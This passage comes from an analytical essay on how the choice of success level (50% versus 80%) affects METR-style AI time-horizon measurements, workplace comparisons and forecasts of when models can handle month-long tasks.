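The table compares these figures with METR's measurements of Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026.

| Source of the estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| OpenAI's work in October, from the two success rates | about 2 h 13 min | about 16 min |
| OpenAI's work, implied by Naam's ratios | – | about 12 min |
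| Google's work, implied by Naam's ratios | – | about 9 min |
| Naam's estimate for the best models on 1 September | – | 26.7 h |

The choice of 80% helps explain why the workplace horizons sound so short. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates, the 80% horizon is about an eighth of the 50% horizon. But the choice cannot by itself explain Naam's ratios, because both sides of the comparison use 80%. METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 are between four and six times as long as those from OpenAI's success rates at both levels, so the gap would remain at 50%.

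Part of the difference between Naam's larger and smaller ratios comes from comparing different models. Matching the models reduces the ratio from 133 to 33 for OpenAI and from 177 to 41 for Google, a factor of about four in each case.

The remaining ratios depend on converting an index score into a METR horizon. The 80% horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 is only about six times Naam's implied figure for OpenAI and eight times the one for Google. That leaves a factor of five to six, which could come from progress since Claude Opus 4.6 or from errors in the conversion. To separate the two, METR would have to measure the models the companies' staff were using.

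Even the measured horizon is several times longer than the workplace ones, though differences in how people estimate task length could explain much of the gap. METR's human times are for people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers in its small check on real issues. If OpenAI's task lengths are for its own researchers, who know the code, a 12-minute task there might take a METR contractor 1 to 3.6 hours. That range includes Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, but the ratio may not hold at OpenAI.

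METR's tasks also come with clear instructions, unlike much of the work in most jobs. METR later found that agents did substantially worse under holistic scoring than under automatic scoring. In Epoch AI's email example, a model that writes well may not know the user's schedule, what the user discussed with a colleague last week or whether the user wants the job on offer. An employer could not tell from a higher success level on METR's tasks whether the model had that information.

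Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam responds to. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 1, the impossible tasks would halve the agent's 80% horizon but shorten its 50% horizon by only a fifth. If more than one task in five were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work within one company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but at 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). With the slope of 0.66 from OpenAI's October figures, that gap corresponds to a fortyfold difference in task length. The coding tasks may well have been longer, but an OpenAI researcher deciding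 what to delegate would learn more from these two success rates than from a single horizon for all research work.

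## How does the choice of success level change a forecast?

Forecasters use horizons to estimate when AI will manage tasks of a given length, such as a month of skilled work. Asking for 80% success instead of 50% makes the date later. If both horizons double every D months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length later than the 50% horizon by

lag = D · log₂(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons. Ord did this calculation in 2025 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes. That fourfold gap is two doublings, or a lag of 14 months at 7 months per doubling. Claude Opus 4.6 had a wider gap of about tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, but its lag is only 12 months at the faster rate of 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

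On METR's logistic curve, the 50% and 80% horizons are 2/β doublings apart, where β is the curve's slope. If the horizon doubles every D months, the 80% horizon trails the 50% one by 2D/β months. For the 99% horizon, 6.6 replaces the 2. At the newer pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the 99% horizon would trail the 50% one by two years with a slope of 1, and by more than three years with a slope of 0.6. Ord's constant-hazard curve, with 7-month doublings, gave lags of about one year at 80% success, two at 90%, four at 99% and six at 99.9%. The newer pace would roughly halve these lags, though nobody knows the true shape of the curve at such high success levels.

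The formula also applies to disputes about measurement. If METR's 80% horizons are half as long as they should be, forecasts based on them predict dates that are one doubling time too late, which is now less than four months.

### Do both horizons grow at the same rate?

The formula fails if the two horizons grow at different rates, and even a small difference matters. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.4 hours, and both double every 4 months, the 80% horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) about 9 months after the 50% horizon does. If the 80% horizon instead doubles every 5 months, the delay is more than 15 months, and it increases with task length.

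METR's 2025 data showed nearly identical doubling times at 50% and 80% success, and most later evidence is consistent with this. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) used TH1.1 horizons to estimate when organizations might build software instead of buying it. The best models' 50% horizon had doubled every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. The paper's projected dates for 80% success imply a doubling time of about 136 days. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* replaced the logistic with a curve that assumes only that success doesn't rise as tasks get longer. On 18 models, it found that the 80% horizon doubled every 111 to 121 days.

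Over a longer period, the doubling times at 50% and 80% success match less closely. For a trend starting in 2019, the dates Malo and colleagues give imply doubling times of about 177 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. These figures could be off by up to two weeks because the dates are only to the month, but the 80% horizon may have grown somewhat more slowly.

The suspicion that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is widening comes mainly from two Anthropic models. In METR's first estimates, the 50% horizon was 10.6 times the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, and the ratio was about 10 for Claude Opus 4.6. For OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the ratio stayed between 3.5 and 6.8. METR later estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for Opus 4.5, which makes its ratio about 7.

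The model with the largest TH1.1 estimate was released in April 2026. Malo and colleagues give it a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, a ratio of 5.6, which is back in the earlier range. The 50% horizon is 7.6 times GPT-5's from August 2025, and the 80% horizon is 7.4 times GPT-5's. The close match is partly luck, because METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours and GPT-5's figures come from the older suite. Still, if the ratio between the two horizons were rising steadily, these figures should have shown it.

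The wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was probably more a result of how METR fits its curves than a lasting change in the models. Barry's work for METR also supports this, since a slope shared by all models predicted unseen results best and failures on easy tasks explained much of the gap for Opus 4.6.

The 50% and 80% horizons could also grow at different rates temporarily. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a horizon should cross that range quickly. The best models' 50% horizon crossed it first and their 80% horizon later, which would first widen the gap between them and then narrow it. A forecaster who compared the two growth rates over a single year could mistake a temporary difference for a lasting one.

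### Errors in level and errors in pace

An error in the level of a horizon shifts every forecast date by the same amount, but the shift from an error in the doubling time grows the further ahead the forecast goes. In the robustness check that ErnestScribbler published in November 2026, horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 but doubling times by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at METR's latest pace. A 10% error in the doubling time would shift the date by that much only in a forecast 12 doublings ahead, when a 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 49,000 hours.

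The check covered uncertainty in the human times, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. It could not cover the possible bias from METR giving harder tasks to stronger people. That would make the human times for those tasks too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa described a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR guesses how long they take people. A consistent error in those guesses could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025. It would affect the 50% trend more than the 80% trend, because the best models' 50% horizons already fall among those longer tasks. Even so, Kwa considered the pace of the long-run trend far more important than any one model's horizon.

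### Dates for month-long tasks

Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* predicts when the best model will be able to do one-month tasks, at both success levels and under several kinds of growth. The table shows the average predicted dates. Its two 80% columns use Moss's definitions. The typical horizon is for a task of average difficulty for its length, and the marginal horizon is for a randomly chosen one.

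| Growth of the horizon | 50% | 80%, typical | 80%, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Power law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |

Under exponential growth the doubling time is constant, at about 4.3 months in Moss's fit. In the other two rows, doublings get faster over time. A fourth curve, which levels off, almost never reaches a one-month time horizon. All four fit the existing data about equally well.

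Moving from 50% to marginal 80% success delays the date by 25 months under exponential growth and by 14 months under quadratic growth. Changing from exponential to quadratic growth brings the date forward by 10 months at 50% and by 21 months at marginal 80%. For one-month tasks, the success level can therefore matter as much as the kind of growth, but only with the marginal definition. With the typical definition, moving from 50% to 80% delays the date by three to five months.

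Moss also projected when the horizons would reach 125 years. Under exponential growth, the 50% horizon reaches that length in July 2032 and the marginal 80% horizon in August 2034, again 25 months later. The kind of growth affects the forecast more when the target is further ahead. For this target, quadratic growth makes the 50% date 31 months earlier and the marginal 80% date 44 months earlier.

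Moss wrote that correcting the 80% horizons changes timelines by no more than about a year. That is roughly true of the faster-than-exponential curves, but under exponential growth the marginal horizon reaches one month 20 months after the typical one. The correction is probably too large, because Moss's marginal horizons were much shorter than METR's and Barry's. If the 50% horizon is 5 to 10 times the 80% one, as METR's measurements of most recent models suggest, then with a 4.3-month doubling time the 80% horizon would reach one month 10 to 14 months after the 50% horizon does, between July and November 2029.

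Malo and colleagues used METR's trends to project when AI time horizons would reach a working day, week, month and year. Based on models released since 2023, they projected that the 50% horizon would reach a working month in September 2027 and the 80% horizon in September 2028. With the trend from 2019, the dates were November 2028 and August 2030. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 12 months to the forecast with the recent trend and 21 months with the longer one. The choice of starting year has a slightly larger effect, since using 2019 delays the 50% date by 14 months and the 80% date by 23.

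Their 50% date from the recent trend is a year earlier than Moss's exponential one, although the doubling times are almost the same. They count a month as 167 working hours. Reaching a calendar month of 730 hours would take another two doublings, or about nine months, so if Moss used calendar months, that would explain most of the difference.

Malo and colleagues also tested such projections by fitting the 50% trend to models from 2023 and 2024 and comparing it with the eight leading models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than projected, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times the predicted one. That error is nearly two doublings, almost as much as the gap between a 50% and an 80% horizon when the slope is 1.

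### Which levels forecasters use

Forecasters disagree about which level to use. The best-known forecast at 80% is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that projected the 80% horizon along a faster-than-exponential curve. An 80% level suits a forecast of when AI could take over programmers' work, because succeeding only half the time would be a weak standard for that. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the project as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

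The measurements soon fell behind the curve. In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo noted that the curve projected about four hours for the end of that year, while GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and considered this strong evidence against the curve. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, about a sixth of the projected figure. But the model from April 2026 reached 3.1 hours, only about half a year behind the curve.

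Naam compared *AI 2027*'s projected curve with workplace data and found that it was 111 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 114 times Google's. Naam estimated that METR horizons for matching models were 33 and 41 times the same workplace figures, or about a third of what *AI 2027* had projected. By this comparison, models were behind the scenario on benchmarks, but the gap between their benchmark and workplace horizons was far larger. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

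In the project's later AI Futures Model, the assumed growth in time horizons affects the forecast more than the choice of success level could. According to Kwa's note for METR, changing one parameter, which sets how the difficulty of each further doubling changes, can move the arrival of an "Automated Coder" between 2028 and 2050. Moss associates that milestone with a 125-year time horizon. In Moss's projections, the choice of success level changed the date of reaching that horizon by about two years at most.

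Other forecasters use the 50% horizon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that it might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but it reached only a little over 2 hours. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run, and concluded that progress had sped up, but not by much.

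In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within two months, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the estimate to over 100 hours. That increase was about as large as a typical gap between 50% and 80% horizons.

Readers can easily misjudge forecasts that use different success levels. *AI 2027* forecast an 80% horizon of four hours for the end of 2025, while Cotra originally forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. If the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon, four hours at 80% corresponds to 20 hours at 50%. *AI 2027* therefore forecast almost the same ability a year earlier than Cotra did, even though its four-hour figure looks far more cautious.

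### Comparing models with people instead

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post from early 2026, proposes dropping fixed success levels and finding the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than people. It argues that neither 50% nor 80% has any known connection to what people achieve. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 had longer horizons at both levels than the people METR timed. People's 50% horizon was 98 minutes, compared with 137 for GPT-5. The same fit puts people's 80% horizon at about 8 minutes, compared with 25 for GPT-5.

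People do better on long tasks, however, because their success rate falls more slowly. The post therefore fits a logistic curve to the human attempts as well and finds where it crosses the model's curve. If people have a 50% horizon h′ and a slope β′, the crossing point t is given by

ln t = (β · ln h − β′ · ln h′) / (β − β′)

GPT-5 is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than about 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones. The task length at which models match human reliability doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. By simple extrapolation, models would match human reliability on one-month tasks in December 2026, but the 50% horizon would not reach one month until November 2030.

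As a model's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero, so the crossing point grows rapidly towards infinity. The post therefore also includes a hyperbolic fit, which reaches infinity at a definite date and projects that models would beat the human results at every task length in September 2026. A standard statistical comparison strongly favoured the hyperbola over an exponential, but the result was sensitive to which models were included.

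METR regards its human success rates as a weak standard. Its human curve gives a 22% chance of success at 16 hours. The projected date moves only to December 2026 if properly motivated people would succeed 50% of the time, and to April 2027 if they would succeed 80% of the time. The crossing points for individual models move much more. Claude Opus 4.5's was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, with METR's human curve and 36 minutes with the 50% assumption. The post's author warned against taking the first figure literally and concluded that METR needs better human data.

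A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* objected that models' slopes had not moved consistently towards the human slope. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which depends only on the slope, had risen and fallen from model to model. The author replied that slopes had flattened significantly across OpenAI's models, but that the trend was noisy and was significant across all companies only when Claude Opus 4.5 was included.

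I think another objection is more serious. A commenter suspected that Opus 4.5's extreme figure came from failures on tasks much shorter than its supposed horizon. Such failures flatten a model's curve and can bring its slope closer to the human one, so doing worse on easy tasks can give a model a longer human-relative horizon.

The April 2026 model shows how unstable the measure is. Its 50% and 80% horizons were both more than three times as long as those of Opus 4.5, but they imply a slope of about 0.8, compared with about 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and about 0.55 for people. With the same human curve, its crossing point would be roughly 3,000 hours, a tiny fraction of the figure for Opus 4.5.
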